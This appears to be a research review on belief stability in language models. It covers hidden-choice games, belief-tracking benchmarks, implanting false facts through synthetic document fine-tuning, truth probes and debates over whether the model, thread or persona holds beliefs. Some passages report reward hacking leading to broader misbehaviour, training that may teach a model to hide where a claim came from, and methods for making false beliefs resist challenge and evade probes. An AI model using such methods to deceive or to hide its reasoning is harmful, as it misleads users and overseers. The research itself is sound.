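Other researchers avoid disputed opinions by using tasks where changing an answer is clearly inconsistent. Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Probing the Lack of Stable Internal Beliefs in LLMs*, had models play a version of twenty questions. One model secretly chose one of ten numbers or ten objects, and another tried to identify it with yes-or-no questions. After each turn, the researchers copied the conversation and, in the copy, asked the first model which item it had chosen. The real game continued without that question, so asking it couldn't influence later answers.

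The table shows the percentage of turns on which the named item changed:

| Model | Numbers | Numbers, with reasoning | Objects | Objects, with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 43.4 | – | 22.6 | – |
| Seed-1.6 | 17.4 | 28.6 | 11.3 | 11.1 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 38.5 | 54.3 | 37.7 | 27.0 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 100.0 | 71.2 | 12.3 | 33.4 |

These are old models, but they changed the item at least once in 94 per cent or more of the games. Random sampling isn't the main cause, because the researchers had the models always pick the most likely token wherever the software allowed it. GPT-4o's yes-or-no answers never contradicted one another, so its opponent couldn't tell that the item kept changing.

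Huang, Sun and colleagues (2025) found the same weakness by asking about possible numbers in separate queries. A model that had settled on 7 should say yes to 7 and no to every other number, but the models' probabilities didn't single out one number. In a second game, models drifted as the questions accumulated and eventually contradicted themselves.

Remembering a number it has thought of but not stated is an unusually hard test for a language model, because it computes everything in a conversation from its weights and the text so far. Chat systems usually discard a model's private reasoning between turns, so a number that appeared only there is gone by the next question. Saved activations from earlier in the conversation don't help much, since the software could recompute them from the same text. A commenter on the LessWrong post *There is no one there* compares the model to a person who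 wakes up with no memory of yesterday and finds a transcript of themselves saying they had thought of a number. That person can't say what the number was, however conscious they are.

*LLMs Can't Play Hangman* proves that an agent limited to the public conversation can't keep a secret and stay consistent with it. In hangman, if the transcript and the weights together determine the secret word, anyone who can run the model can work it out. Otherwise, two continuations of the same transcript can end up with different words. Ordinary chat models failed the paper's tests whatever their size, and adding a private memory restored consistency.

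So these games don't show that a model's beliefs about the world are unstable. The weights store the fact that Paris is the capital of France, so the model can use it in every new turn, but they don't record which number the model "chose" a minute ago. The games do show that a model can say it has made a choice when no lasting state corresponds to that choice.

Luo and colleagues also tried to fix the problem by training Qwen 2.5 14B, penalising it when its probabilities for the ten numbers departed from those at the start of the game. After training, the number it named changed on 14 per cent of turns, down from 37 per cent. But the model still contradicted itself in every game when answering questions about the number, as it had before training.

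### When to stay and when to move

The hidden-choice games test only whether a model keeps its beliefs. *When Should Models Change Their Minds?* (Xu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) introduces BeliefTrack, a test that also requires the model to change them. In one task, the model sees sets of three numbers that follow or break a hidden rule, and after each set it lists all the candidate rules that still fit. Suppose the candidates are that the numbers ascend, that they add up to more than 10, and that the largest and smallest differ by at most 5.

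| New text | Rules that still fit |
|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3 follows the rule | Ascending; differ by at most 5 |
| 3, 9, 12 follows the rule | Ascending |
| 2, 4, 6 follows the rule | Ascending |
| Correction: 3, 9, 12 breaks the rule | Differ by at most 5 |
| A professor insists that the numbers must add up to more than 10 | Differ by at most 5 |

A wrong list counts as a failure to stay if it comes after the third line, because 2, 4, 6 adds nothing new, and as a failure to update if it comes after the correction. The professor's remark tests whether the model ignores noise, and the model fails only if it gets the list right without the remark and wrong with it. A second task has the same structure but uses faults in an electrical circuit instead of rules, and instrument readings instead of numbers.

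On the rule problems, Qwen3.5 9B failed to keep its answer in 47 per cent of cases, failed to update it in 60 per cent and failed to ignore noise in 84 per cent. In a smaller trial on rule problems with noise, GPT-5.2 made errors in 20 per cent. Appeals to authority harmed performance more than remarks that endorsed the model's answer or put it under stress.

The scoring makes Qwen's failure rates look worse than they would in ordinary use. The researchers ran each problem three times and counted it as a failure if any run went wrong. If the runs were independent, a model that failed in 19 per cent of them would have a reported failure rate of 47 per cent. A model could also be marked as a "failure to stay" without changing its belief, because giving the same wrong list at every turn counts as a failure.

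Xu and colleagues then trained two small models with a reward for accurate belief states. The reward is the number of rules that appear in both the model's list and the correct list, divided by the number that appear in either. If the correct list contains only "ascending" and the model also lists "differ by at most 5", the reward is one half. This training cut failure rates by 70.9 per cent on average, with an average cut of 86.5 per cent on the task a model had trained on and 55.2 per cent on the other task, so the models had learned more than the details of one puzzle. They also became better at ignoring noise, although the training examples contained none. Prompting the models to track the evidence carefully was much less effective, and for Qwen3.5 9B it sometimes made the results worse.

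The researchers reproduced part of the improvement in the untrained models by adding the average difference between the trained and untrained models' activations to the untrained models' own. This cut failures by 46.1 per cent on average. The untrained models sometimes ranked a correct rule first when asked to order the candidates, yet left it out of their list. Some failures therefore seem to arise when a model reports its belief, after it has identified the right rule.

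BeliefTrack specifies exactly what counts as evidence. Outside the test, a professor's opinion about a rule is often evidence. The researchers warn that a model could stop responding to legitimate corrections if it filters out too much.

A model can also fail BeliefTrack because it is bad at the puzzles. *Assessing the Belief Consistency of Large Language Models on the Logical Conversation Process* (Tsujimura, Rikters and colleagues, 2026) avoids this problem by using multiple-choice questions on which every option is correct, then checking whether the model's belief stays consistent as the conversation grows. Size alone did not make models more consistent. Further training on code and mathematics did, but the models trained this way also made more logical errors. Counting the logical errors in a model's text may therefore be a poor way to judge how stable its beliefs are.

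### Do related facts hold a belief in place?

A model can give the same answer every time and still abandon it under slight pressure. In *Illusions of Confidence?*, Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) found 995 questions that Qwen3 30B answered correctly in all 30 attempts. When they added misleading context, its accuracy on those questions fell to 33.8 per cent. In their example, a model always names Marcelo Viana as the Brazilian vice-president of the International Mathematical Union in 2012, until several other agents all say it was Jacob Palis.

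The researchers suspected that a fact is more secure when the model also knows the facts around it, such as the rest of Viana's career. They wrote about eight related questions for each fact and calculated a *neighbour-consistency* score:

*S* = *p** × (*p*₁ × *p*₂ × … × *p*ₘ)^(1/*m*).

Here *p** is how often the model gets the main question right, and *p*₁ to *p*ₘ are how often it gets each of the *m* related questions right. If a model always gets the main question right and gets four related ones right 100, 90, 80 and 50 per cent of the time, the product is 0.36 and the score is its fourth root, 0.77. If it always gets one of the four wrong, the score is 0.

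The researchers then took only facts that a model had answered correctly every time and compared the 35 per cent with the highest scores to the 35 per cent with the lowest. The table shows how far accuracy fell when other agents put pressure on the model:

| Model | Fall for high-scoring facts | Fall for low-scoring facts |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 32B | 16.0% | 25.7% |
| Qwen3 30B | 17.6% | 28.8% |
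| Qwen3 30B Thinking | 11.3% | 22.6% |
| OLMo 2 32B | 18.7% | 28.3% |

Correct answers to related questions therefore predict whether a fact will survive. In Qwen3 30B, a single dissenting agent that gave the right answer also helped noticeably, as it does in experiments on human conformity. Asking a model to reconsider its answer in a second turn reduced the damage in nearly every setting, but asking it to reason step by step before answering sometimes increased it.

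The researchers conclude that robust beliefs are structured, meaning that knowing related facts helps keep each belief stable. But the score may only reflect differences in confidence that 30 attempts can't reveal. A model that gives the right answer with probability 0.98 has a better than even chance of getting 30 out of 30, and so does one with probability 0.9999. Suppose these are also their degrees of belief, and both are then given testimony that is 50 times more likely if the answer is wrong than if it is right. The first model's belief should fall to about 0.49 and the second's only to 0.995. Both would be updating correctly, and their initial confidence would explain the difference without any role for related facts.

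Some of the movement is reasonable for the same reason. Few people could name a vice-president of the International Mathematical Union from memory, and if several informed colleagues agree on a name, that is good evidence for it. This defence is weaker for other tests in the study, where the context contained only true statements about the wrong candidate, such as facts about Leibniz when the answer was Newton, and never addressed the question. Accuracy still fell sharply on the low-scoring facts as these statements accumulated, but held up relatively well on the high-scoring ones.

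The researchers also taught Qwen2.5 32B 100 facts it had not known, and trained it to give the same answers when related or irrelevant text came first. It then got 93 per cent right without interference and 61 per cent with it. With two ordinary training methods, it got 92 and 85 per cent right without interference, but only 31 and 33 per cent with it. All the interference was misleading, so a model that had just learned to ignore its context would also have done well. To rule that out, the researchers would have to teach the model some false facts in the same way and see whether it gave them up when the context contained a genuine correction.

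## Can training give a model a belief that holds?

Teaching a model something false is a useful experiment because it makes it easier to tell where the model got the claim. A model that says to bake cakes at 350°F may be repeating any of thousands of recipes. If researchers train it to accept 450°F and it later writes code that sets an oven to 450°F, the number almost certainly came from their training. They can then test whether the model uses the claim in tasks that look nothing like the training text, and how it responds when someone disputes the claim.

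Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, used experiments like this to measure *belief depth*, or how far an implanted claim behaves like ordinary knowledge. Belief depth has three parts. *Generality* is whether the model uses the claim in tasks that depend on it only indirectly. *Robustness* is whether the claim survives the model's own scrutiny and other people's arguments. *Internal representation* is whether the activations for the claim resemble those for true statements. Unlike Herrmann and Levinstein's criteria, these don't include accuracy, so a deep belief can be false.

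### Three ways to implant a claim

The researchers compared three methods, mainly on Llama 3.3 70B, which is now well behind the best models. The first was prompting. Claude 4.5 Sonnet wrote 20 system prompts (instructions at the start of the context) that argued for the claim as convincingly as possible, and the researchers used the most effective one.

The second method edits the weights directly. A program called AlphaEdit looks for the layer that holds a fact and changes the weights there, so that the model completes "The capital of France is" with "Rome" instead of "Paris".

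The third, *synthetic document fine-tuning*, trains the model on invented news articles, academic papers, textbook passages and other documents that treat the claim as true. For each claim, a language model wrote 40,000 documents of about 500 tokens each, for roughly 80 dollars. The researchers mixed these with 40,000 ordinary web pages, because otherwise the trained model tended to bring up the claim in unrelated conversations.

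They implanted 24 false claims in four grades of plausibility:

- five about events after the model's training data ended, for example that President Trump abandoned the tariffs of April 2025 within days;
- five about earlier events, for example that the golfer Dustin Johnson turned down a move to the LIV tour in 2022;
- five subtle technical falsehoods, for example that Roman concrete repairs itself by absorbing methane;
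- nine egregious falsehoods, for example that gravity follows an inverse-cube law.

The first group is the least informative. The real events were often surprising, so even the untrained model tended to favour the false versions.

### A cake at 450°F

One of the egregious claims was that professional bakers recommend 450°F for cakes. To test how broadly the model applied this claim, Slocum and colleagues asked it to write code for a smart oven, which requires choosing a baking temperature. They also asked about temperature-related safety rules in commercial bakery kitchens, without mentioning the claim. Finally, they asked for a rough estimate of what bakeries spend on maintaining equipment. They explain that this estimate depends on how long ovens last, which depends on how hot they run.

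Claude 4 Sonnet judged whether each response matched the false account or the true one, and the researchers left out ambiguous responses. Both prompting and training on documents made the model use implanted claims in all three kinds of task, though less often in practical tasks when the claim was egregiously false. Direct editing mostly failed and often implanted one consequence of a claim without the rest, so the model had no consistent account to reason from.

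The variety of the training documents mattered more than these results alone suggest. When the researchers kept the number of documents at 40,000 but generated them from fewer distinct prompts, the model answered direct questions about the claim, such as what the baking temperature is, just as well, but it used the claim much less in indirect reasoning.

Training a model on documents doesn't always change what it does. *Understanding LLM generalization through fine-tuning* trained models on documents about factory farming, the gig economy and medical overdiagnosis. The training changed the sentiment of the models' answers to direct questions on those subjects, but not their behaviour on practical tasks. These subjects are contested, and a model can express a more negative opinion about them without having learned anything that would change how it does a task.

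### Prompted claims collapse under challenge

Prompting worked about as well as document training on tests of generality, but the two differed when the researchers challenged the claims. In one test, the researchers told the model that it had just been trained on something false and should answer from common sense and first principles. In another, the model had to find the errors in a text that supported the claim. In a third, Claude 4 Sonnet argued against the claim over four turns.

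One of the claims about earlier events was that Kansas voters had approved an amendment removing abortion protections in August 2022, by 52 to 48 per cent. In fact they rejected it. When warned that it had learned something false, the prompted model gave the real result, while the document-trained model repeated that the amendment had passed. For most of the 24 claims, the warning reduced belief slightly in document-trained models and substantially in prompted ones. The document-trained models also held their position in debate, and some tried to persuade their opponent. They were more likely to give up egregious claims than other claims.

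Slocum and colleagues implanted six false claims in Qwen3 32B, then had it reason for longer and told it to look for contradictions. None of their four ways of extending its reasoning consistently weakened its belief in the claims up to about 1,200 tokens, after which the model mostly repeated itself. It switched between supporting and rejecting a claim in at most 10 per cent of its passages of reasoning. In one passage, it noted that 350°F is common advice for cakes but still settled on 450°F. The researchers suggest that training in reasoning gives models little incentive to question what they already believe.

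Document training might instead teach a model only to pretend that a claim is true. *How can you tell if you've instilled a false belief* showed that a model can pass some tests of belief by pretending. A model told to pretend that a false claim was true got a perfect score on all four of the main measures from earlier work. The post suggested a harder test, in which acting on the false claim would conflict with another of the model's goals, such as avoiding harm.

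Slocum and colleagues ran a test of this kind. When a wrong answer would cause real harm, a model told to pretend gave up subtle claims and claims about earlier events much more often than a model trained on documents did. Pretence therefore doesn't explain why document training worked on those claims. The test assumes that a model avoids harm to the same degree whatever role it is playing, which the post's author doubts.

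### Two laws of gravity in one model

The most puzzling case is the claim that gravity weakens with the cube of distance instead of the square. Doubling the distance between two bodies cuts the force to a quarter under the real law but to an eighth under the false one, which wouldn't allow planets to keep stable orbits. The document-trained model used the false law when solving physics problems, and the law influenced its estimates of the chance of finding planets around other stars. But when the researchers asked it to criticise a text that stated the inverse-cube law, it identified the law as false.

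Part of this change may be reasonable. In the published example, which concerns Kansas, the prompt told the model that the text came from a model with false beliefs and asked what was false about them. A person who had learned the wrong law might also become suspicious if told that the page contained an error. For egregious claims, the tested model identified the error somewhat more often when told that another model had written the text than when told that it had written the text itself.

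But a hint that something is wrong doesn't reveal which law is right, so the model must still have had the inverse-square law in its weights. Document training apparently added a second law without removing the first, and the wording of the request determined which one the model used. A physicist who calculated with one law and marked it wrong in a student's essay would have no settled belief about gravity. The same seems true of this model, although its solutions to physics problems alone would suggest otherwise.

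The Kansas claim didn't split in this way. Given a similar request, the document-trained model looked for errors elsewhere in the text and again concluded that the amendment had passed. Plausibility therefore seems to matter a great deal. Across the 24 claims, on most measures, the probability the untrained model gave to the false answer explained nearly 60 per cent of the variation in how well the claim took hold.

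### What the activations show

Slocum and colleagues first used an ordinary truth probe, trained on facts unrelated to the claims. It classified most of the implanted claims as true and the facts they replaced as false, except in the most egregious cases. It did this whether the claims were implanted by prompting or by training on documents. But the model abandoned the prompted claims when challenged, so an ordinary probe evidently can't distinguish a claim the model would defend from one it is only going along with.

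The researchers then ran a stricter test on the smaller Llama 3.1 8B. They implanted 20 false claims and 20 true ones, and added 20 subjects with no implanted claims. They trained a probe on 59 of the 60 subjects to separate true from false, tested it on the one left out, and repeated this for each subject. Because some of the implanted claims were true, the probe could not succeed just by recognising synthetic training text.

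This probe usually identified the false claims, but the most plausible ones escaped it:

| Document-trained claims | Used in practical tasks? | Survive challenge? | Does the stricter probe detect them? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Events after the training data | Yes | Yes | No |
| Earlier events | Yes | Yes | 2 of 5 |
| Subtle falsehoods | Yes | Mostly | Yes |
| Egregious falsehoods | Less often | Often not | Yes |

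The subtle falsehoods could influence a model's work, and the model could maintain them when challenged, even though it still represented them differently from true statements. This difference doesn't necessarily mean that the model disbelieved them. To find out what the stricter probe was detecting, the researchers used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks activations into many features, each tending to respond to a recognisable kind of text. Some of the features behind the probe's decisions responded to false statements and conspiracy theories. Others responded to hypothetical questions, such as how long a snail would take to go round the moon, or to things being normal rather than unusual.

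The last of these may come from the training documents, which contained far more words such as "surprising" than ordinary web pages do. The probe could therefore have picked out implanted claims by their association with surprise. The features for hypothetical questions are harder to dismiss, because a model that represents a claim as it does hypotheticals may not be treating it as a fact.

### A model trained to accept what its prompt states

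Document training requires training a new model for each set of claims. In *Can You Make Models Believe False Facts in the Prompt?*, Sutradhar and Roger (2026) tried to train one model that would believe any claim placed between two special markers in its prompt. They trained Qwen3 8B on documents about many false claims, with the relevant claim between the markers before each document, then tested it on new claims. They counted a response as showing belief only if the model acted on the claim without citing the prompt as its source, even in its written reasoning.

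Training on 10,000 claims raised the belief rate on simple questions from 0.09 to 0.86. A language model had written both the training claims and the test claims, which probably made the test easier. After training on 4,000 claims, the rate was about 0.76 on new claims from the same source and 0.6 on false statements from two public collections. A larger model, Qwen3.6 27B, acted on the claims about 90 per cent of the time, but it did so without citing the prompt in at most 20 per cent of cases.

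These beliefs held up less well in the push-back test than those from document training on a single claim. In this test, a user asks whether the claim is accurate, then objects twice, the second time saying that authoritative references state the opposite. The original model maintained the false claim throughout only 0.6 per cent of these conversations. The specially trained model did so in 47 per cent, and in 55 per cent after further training that rewarded it for using claims without mentioning where they came from. Sutradhar and Roger acknowledge that this reward may have taught the model to hide the source rather than to believe the claim more firmly.

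For this reason, they also looked inside the model with the Jacobian lens, a method that translates activations in the middle layers into the words they make more likely in the output. They counted how many of the ten leading tokens were words such as "false" and "wrong". Just after reading a claim between the markers, the original model averaged 0.534 such words when the claim was false and 0.007 when it was true. The trained model averaged 0.013 for false claims and 0.010 for true ones, so its activations showed almost no sign that a claim was false.

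But the training also weakened this signal for unmarked false statements in the system prompt. The count fell from 1.74 in the original model to between 0.31 and 0.34 in the trained ones. The model may have become worse at detecting falsehoods in prompts generally, as well as learning to accept marked claims.

Training a model on confident documents about one false claim also seems to make it more likely to accept other false claims. The researchers asked models whether invented things, such as a mineral called orrenite, were real. The original model gave an average probability of 0.008 that they were. The average rose to 0.343 after document training on one false claim, and was 0.116 for the model trained on many marked claims.

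### A belief that fails to guide later learning

Jose and Stastny (2026), in *Shallow Beliefs*, tested whether an implanted belief affects what a model learns next, which belief depth does not cover. Their experiment concerned reward hacking, which means getting a good score by exploiting flaws in the scoring, such as by ending a program before its tests can run. Models that learn to reward hack sometimes start to behave badly in unrelated situations. Telling a model during training that reward hacking is acceptable can prevent this wider bad behavior, apparently because the model no longer treats its cheating as a sign of bad character.

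The researchers tried to do the same in advance. They trained Llama 3.3 70B on about 56,000 documents that presented reward hacking as compatible with good behaviour. The model passed tests of generality and robustness adapted from Slocum and colleagues. They then trained it on coding problems that rewarded cheating. The implanted belief increased misbehaviour. On a combined measure, the model's four training runs scored between 0.37 and 0.55, compared with 0.25 to 0.36 for models that had not been trained on the documents.

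A similar experiment worked when the documents described a new association. The researchers taught a model that reward hackers favour consequentialist answers to ethical questions, meaning answers that judge actions by their results. After the model learned to cheat, it gave such answers much more often. Jose and Stastny conclude that document training adds new associations more easily than it overrides old ones, as the gravity case also suggests. But "reward hacking is acceptable" is partly a value judgement, and the documents had already increased misbehaviour on one test before the model learned to cheat. This makes it a less clean test of belief than a false baking temperature.

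### What this suggests about ordinary knowledge

*Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) points out that checking whether an implanted belief took hold requires much the same methods as checking for any other belief. It also suggests that a belief's stability across contexts depends mostly on its content rather than on how the model acquired it. If so, the differences between the Kansas and gravity examples should apply to ordinary knowledge too. A fact that appears in many kinds of text and fits with what else the model knows should be stable, while one that conflicts with other knowledge may appear only when a prompt favours it.

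The experiments also suggest that acquiring a belief in training is quite unlike weighing evidence. Slocum and colleagues varied whether their documents named well-known people and institutions, fictional ones, or none, and found no difference in how strongly the model believed the claims. They also put a notice at the top of all 40,000 documents saying that the text was synthetic and meant to make language models believe something false. An ideal reader would have learned almost nothing from documents with that notice. It weakened the model's belief in the egregious claims but had little or no effect on the others, although the model could recognise the documents as false when asked.

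So a model, like a person, can hold a belief firmly without ever having had good grounds for it. This makes a belief's robustness poor evidence of whether it was justified.

### Belief or stubbornness?

Whether a model should keep a claim under challenge depends on the challenger's evidence and arguments. In the published Kansas debate, Claude argues that a vote of 52 to 48 is too narrow to have had immediate legal consequences. This is a poor argument, because an amendment that passes narrowly still passes. Claude also never cites the actual result, so a model that believed the implanted account would be right to keep believing it. In Sutradhar and Roger's push-back test, the user mentions authoritative references but doesn't quote any, so a model could reasonably keep a belief it held strongly.

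Other replies are harder to defend. One of Sutradhar and Roger's models had a prompt stating that Bill Gates founded Apple in Seattle in 1995. When a user pointed out that Apple's own history places the founding in Cupertino in 1976, the model attributed the confusion to an invented 2006 rebranding of the Cupertino headquarters. Slocum and colleagues' models also tended to explain contradictions away, often with vague remarks about needing a nuanced understanding. A model that can always invent an explanation will score well on robustness however strong the evidence against its belief.

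The best evidence that document-trained beliefs are more than stubbornness comes from a test by Slocum and colleagues that used a simulated web search. When the search returned a detailed account of the truth, models trained on false claims believed those claims substantially less. When it returned a detailed account of a false claim to a model that had not been trained on it, that model often abandoned the truth. The two effects were about the same size for most types of claim. The implanted beliefs therefore gave way to documents about as readily as genuine knowledge did, which is what we would expect if the model held both in the same way. The results also mean that a single convincing web page can displace something the model has correctly learned.

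## Does a belief belong to the model, the conversation or the role?

Suppose a model is given a convincing but false web page in one conversation and then answers that cakes should bake at 450°F. In another conversation, the same weights produce the usual answer, 350°F. If the weights hold the belief, the model contradicts itself. If each instance holds its own beliefs, the two instances reasonably disagree, because only one was given the page. If the belief belongs to a role, such as the helpful assistant, the answers count as a contradiction only if both come from the same role.

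The choice changes the verdict on real results too. Gemini's probabilities for a blockade of Taiwan and for no blockade, which added up to more than 1, came from separate conversations. One believer with both probabilities is incoherent, but two instances could each be coherent and simply disagree. (A bettor could still profit if one company had to honour both bets.)

This defence can explain away too much. If every reply had its own believer, no model could contradict itself, and we couldn't use a belief to predict the next reply. So each candidate for the believer needs some support besides the contradictions it removes.

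### The conversation as the believer

The philosopher David Chalmers argues in *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models* that users talk to something with "quasi-beliefs", meaning that it behaves as if it believed things. He leaves open whether these are real beliefs. Beckmann and Butlin (2026), in *Where is the Mind?*, list his requirements for this thing. It must do the processing behind the replies, last through the conversation, have coherent beliefs and desires, really have the ones it appears to have, and form a single system.

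Chalmers rejects the model itself as the holder of beliefs, because it is an abstract function that doesn't change during a conversation and behaves very differently in different contexts. Hardware is no better a candidate, because a server in New York may process one turn and a server in Texas the next, while both handle many other conversations. An instance of the model is a better candidate because it can move between machines. *Are LLMs persisting interlocutors* describes Chalmers's comparison of an instance to an online shopping cart, which is a single cart even though computers around the world run it.

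Chalmers ends up preferring the *thread* as the believer, because some services switch models in mid-conversation. A thread is a series of instances, each of which takes over the conversation from the one before. The believer therefore stays the same as long as the conversation continues, even if the model changes.

Beckmann and Butlin object that switching models partway through a conversation replaces the internal states. When Claude had to follow "He saw a carrot and had to grab it" with a rhyming line, a representation of "rabbit" was active before it began the line. If another model took over after the line's first words, "His hunger", it would build its own states from the text and might plan to end on "habit" instead. Beckmann and Butlin conclude that such a conversation contains two minds in succession.

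This argument works better for plans than for beliefs. Both models probably know that Paris is the capital of France, and the second can learn from the transcript what the user has said. Researchers could test the thread view by asking for probabilities just before and just after a switch between models. If the answers differed much more than one model's answers to a repeated question, that would count against a single believer.

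Jonathan Birch, another philosopher, denies that anything persists through a conversation, because only the transcript and the similar weights connect each step to the next. Beckmann and Butlin reply that attention carries far more. When Llama 3 70B processes its 101st token, 8 heads in each of 80 layers can draw on 100 earlier positions, for a total of 64,000 links. But when a conversation changes servers, software usually recomputes this information from the text, so the links don't show that an instance has to store anything beyond the text. The text may still be enough for a belief, since the same weights will produce almost the same state each time they process it.

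According to Beckmann and Butlin, Goldstein and Lederman look for entities whose behaviour can be predicted from a coherent and fairly simple set of beliefs and desires, without dividing the system too finely. They find models too inconsistent and choose instances instead, which tend to be helpful, honest and harmless and to pursue any goals in the prompt. On this view, a believer lasts as long as one such set keeps predicting its behaviour. If predicting the second half of a conversation required a different set, that would be evidence against treating the instance as one believer.

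### Role play

Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds (2023), in *Role-Play with Large Language Models*, attribute beliefs only to the characters a model plays. They call the model and its sampling software a *simulator*, which can produce an enormous range of characters but has no beliefs of its own. Suppose a model trained before Argentina won the 2022 World Cup generates the claim that France are the champions. In their view, the model is playing a knowledgeable person speaking in 2018, and that character believes the claim, but the model doesn't literally believe it.

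Shanahan and colleagues argue that many characters fit the conversation so far, and that each new reply rules some of them out. The model doesn't choose one character in advance, just as it doesn't settle on a secret object when it plays twenty questions. A character therefore lasts as long as the text continues to fit it.

They also suggest how to tell a character's sincere mistake from an invention. If a model gives the same wrong answer many times with little variation, its weights probably contain wrong information. If the answers vary widely, the model is probably making them up. A deceptive character may be consistent with one listener but change its story for another. For example, a dishonest car dealer would lie about the car's age to a buyer who knows only the mileage, and about the mileage to a buyer who knows only the age. Researchers can detect this kind of deception by playing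 both buyers and comparing the dealer's answers.

If a model's information about the truth stayed the same while its roles changed, that would count against the idea that only characters have beliefs. Sturgeon and colleagues found something like this when models played Darwin, since the truth readings for Darwin's mistaken claims barely moved. A defender of the idea could reply that the default assistant is also a role, and that the assistant was playing Darwin. Shanahan and colleagues limit their account to models without fine-tuning, and accept that the distinction between simulator and character may break down after fine-tuning. In *Still "Talking About Large Language Models"* (2024), Shanahan adds that we can use the word "belief" with less caution as systems gain cameras, tools or robot bodies, which let them check, for example, whether a pot is full of water.

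### Personas that recur

Beckmann and Butlin distinguish temporary roles, such as Darwin, from *personas*, which are stable characters that a model can return to without instructions. The assistant is one persona, and another is a malicious character that can appear on unrelated subjects after a model has been trained only to write insecure code. A third may be "Aura", Chalmers's name for the conscious being that some users think they have discovered in long conversations with a chatbot.

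This leads to two further candidates. On the *instance-persona view*, the believer is the part of a conversation in which one persona is active. On the *model-persona view*, it is whatever machinery in a model produces that persona, in any conversation. A user who lost an account and coaxed Aura back in a new conversation would then have found the same believer again. The table shows how many believers each view counts:

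| What holds the belief | Two conversations, same model and persona | One conversation, persona changes | One conversation, model changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Thread | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Instance | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| Instance-persona | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Model-persona | 1 | 2 | 2 |

The model-persona view implies that one believer can hold contradictory beliefs at the same time, for example if two users credibly tell Aura incompatible things about a recent event in separate conversations. Beckmann and Butlin compare this to a person who believes different things at different times because of different experiences. But a person can remember the earlier belief and notice the conflict, while the two conversations never exchange information. The instance-persona view has the opposite difficulty of counting two believers where there seems to be one. When Aura replaces the assistant, it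 begins with access to everything the assistant had worked out, which looks more like one believer changing character.

Beckmann and Butlin tested how a persona continues from one turn to the next. They took a conversation in which Qwen 3 32B had adopted a persona called Aura and edited the saved activations for its earlier replies, shifting them towards the assistant by about 15 per cent without changing the text. When they asked the model ten times who it was, the unedited version called itself a "ghost in the machine" every time and the edited version called itself a "language model" every time. On 12 other questions, the average score fell from 5.5 to 2.1, on a scale from 0 (assistant) to 9 (Aura). The persona therefore depends partly on the model's earlier activations. But this was one conversation, and the questions were about consciousness, morality and safety, so we can infer little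 from it about beliefs on ordinary facts.

Persona views would lose support if there were no boundaries between personas, or if a model's beliefs were the same in all of them. The evidence on whether beliefs differ between personas is mixed. Beckmann and Butlin report that Sturgeon and colleagues found broader changes in truth representations when training had produced the malicious persona than when models played historical figures. Weight changes alone don't explain the difference, because ordinary fine-tuning on a historical character also left those representations largely intact.

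### One case, many instances

*The Artificial Self* argues that we can coherently draw an AI's boundary around the instance, the model or the persona. Smolin and Wilder made part of this choice testable by measuring how much instances of one model agree. In a case from the Werewolf game, for example, they had a model reason in writing about how likely a player named Jamie was to be a werewolf, without requiring a number. They sampled five passages of reasoning for each case, then asked for a probability five separate times after each passage. With 30 cases in each domain, this produced 750 answers per domain from each of two models, Gemma 3 12B and DeepSeek V3.2.

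If the weights and the case fixed the belief, it shouldn't matter which passage an answer followed. To check, Smolin and Wilder used the *intraclass correlation*, which is the share of the variation in answers to one case that comes from differences between passages. Suppose half of the passages lead the model to answer 0.2 or 0.4 with equal probability, and the other half lead it to answer 0.4 or 0.6. The averages after the two kinds of passage are 0.3 and 0.5. Each is 0.1 from the overall average of 0.4, so the variance between passages is 0.1² = 0.01. Each answer is also 0.1 from the average for its own passage, so the variance within passages is 0.01 as well. The intraclass correlation is

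0.01 / (0.01 + 0.01) = 0.5.

It would be 1 if each passage always led to the same answer, and 0 if the passages made no difference.

The measured values were typically about 0.5. With five answers after each of five passages, chance differences between the averages would account for about a sixth of the variation, so the reasoning clearly affects the answers. But the correlation doesn't measure how far apart the instances are, since it would also be 0.5 if the two averages were 0.39 and 0.41 and the answers varied by only 0.01 around them. The prompt for a probability asked for more reasoning first, so each answer followed new text of its own, and the remaining half of the variation isn't necessarily random error in reporting a belief.

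In a second experiment, Smolin and Wilder sampled 20 passages per case and collected all 16 outputs after each one. To predict some of the outputs, they inferred *z* from others that followed either the same passage or a different one about the same case. Outputs from a different passage still predicted behaviour, but those from the same passage generally predicted it better, sometimes much better.

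Smolin and Wilder infer that instances of a model tend to have similar beliefs. The shared case could explain that agreement, as with the two doctors. But it could not explain why answers agree more when they come after the same passage of reasoning. This is good evidence that reasoning gives an instance a judgement of its own, although the later answers may simply follow the conclusion already reached in the passage.

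### Answers that come before the reasoning

Some answers are settled before a model writes any reasoning. *Reasoning Theater* studied this in DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS 120B by trying to predict the model's final answer at successive points in its reasoning. The predictions came from a probe, from making the model answer immediately, and from having another language model read the reasoning so far.

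On general-knowledge questions that mostly required recall, the first two methods did well from the start, long before the text revealed an answer. On graduate-level science questions, all three started near chance and improved gradually. The researchers compared how the accuracy of the probe and the outside reader changed as the reasoning went on. For DeepSeek-R1, the difference in this change was 0.417 on the recall questions and 0.012 on the science questions. For GPT-OSS, the contrast between the two sets of questions was smaller, with differences of 0.435 and 0.227.

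In one example, DeepSeek-R1 was asked what "New World Order" meant. Before the reasoning began, the probe gave the model's eventual answer a probability above 90 per cent, but the model still wrote that it needed to recall the term and went through all four options three times. In a question about Python, the probe's prediction changed when the model identified the version as Python 3, not Python 2. Across the recall questions, reconsiderations, sudden realisations and backtracking were less than half as common per step when the probe's probability stayed above 90 per cent throughout.

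Different instances should largely agree on a fact they can recall, because the weights and the question determine the answer. On a hard problem, the answer develops during one instance's reasoning and could differ in another. If Smolin and Wilder repeated their experiment with recall questions, the probabilities should vary much less from one passage to another. But the probe predicts only which option the model will choose. If the model were playing a schoolboy who gets every capital wrong, a probe might predict "Lyon" as early as it would otherwise predict "Paris".

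### What changes with the assistant

In *The Assistant Axis* (2026), Lu, Gallagher and colleagues studied how firmly models keep to their default persona. They had three open models play up to 275 roles and averaged the activations for each role. The main difference between roles was how closely they resembled the default assistant. They then found the direction from the average role to the assistant and steered the models along it. When told to act as a debugger, Qwen 3 32B normally said it was a language model called Qwen. When steered away from the assistant, it said it was Alex Carter, a software developer with over a decade of experience.

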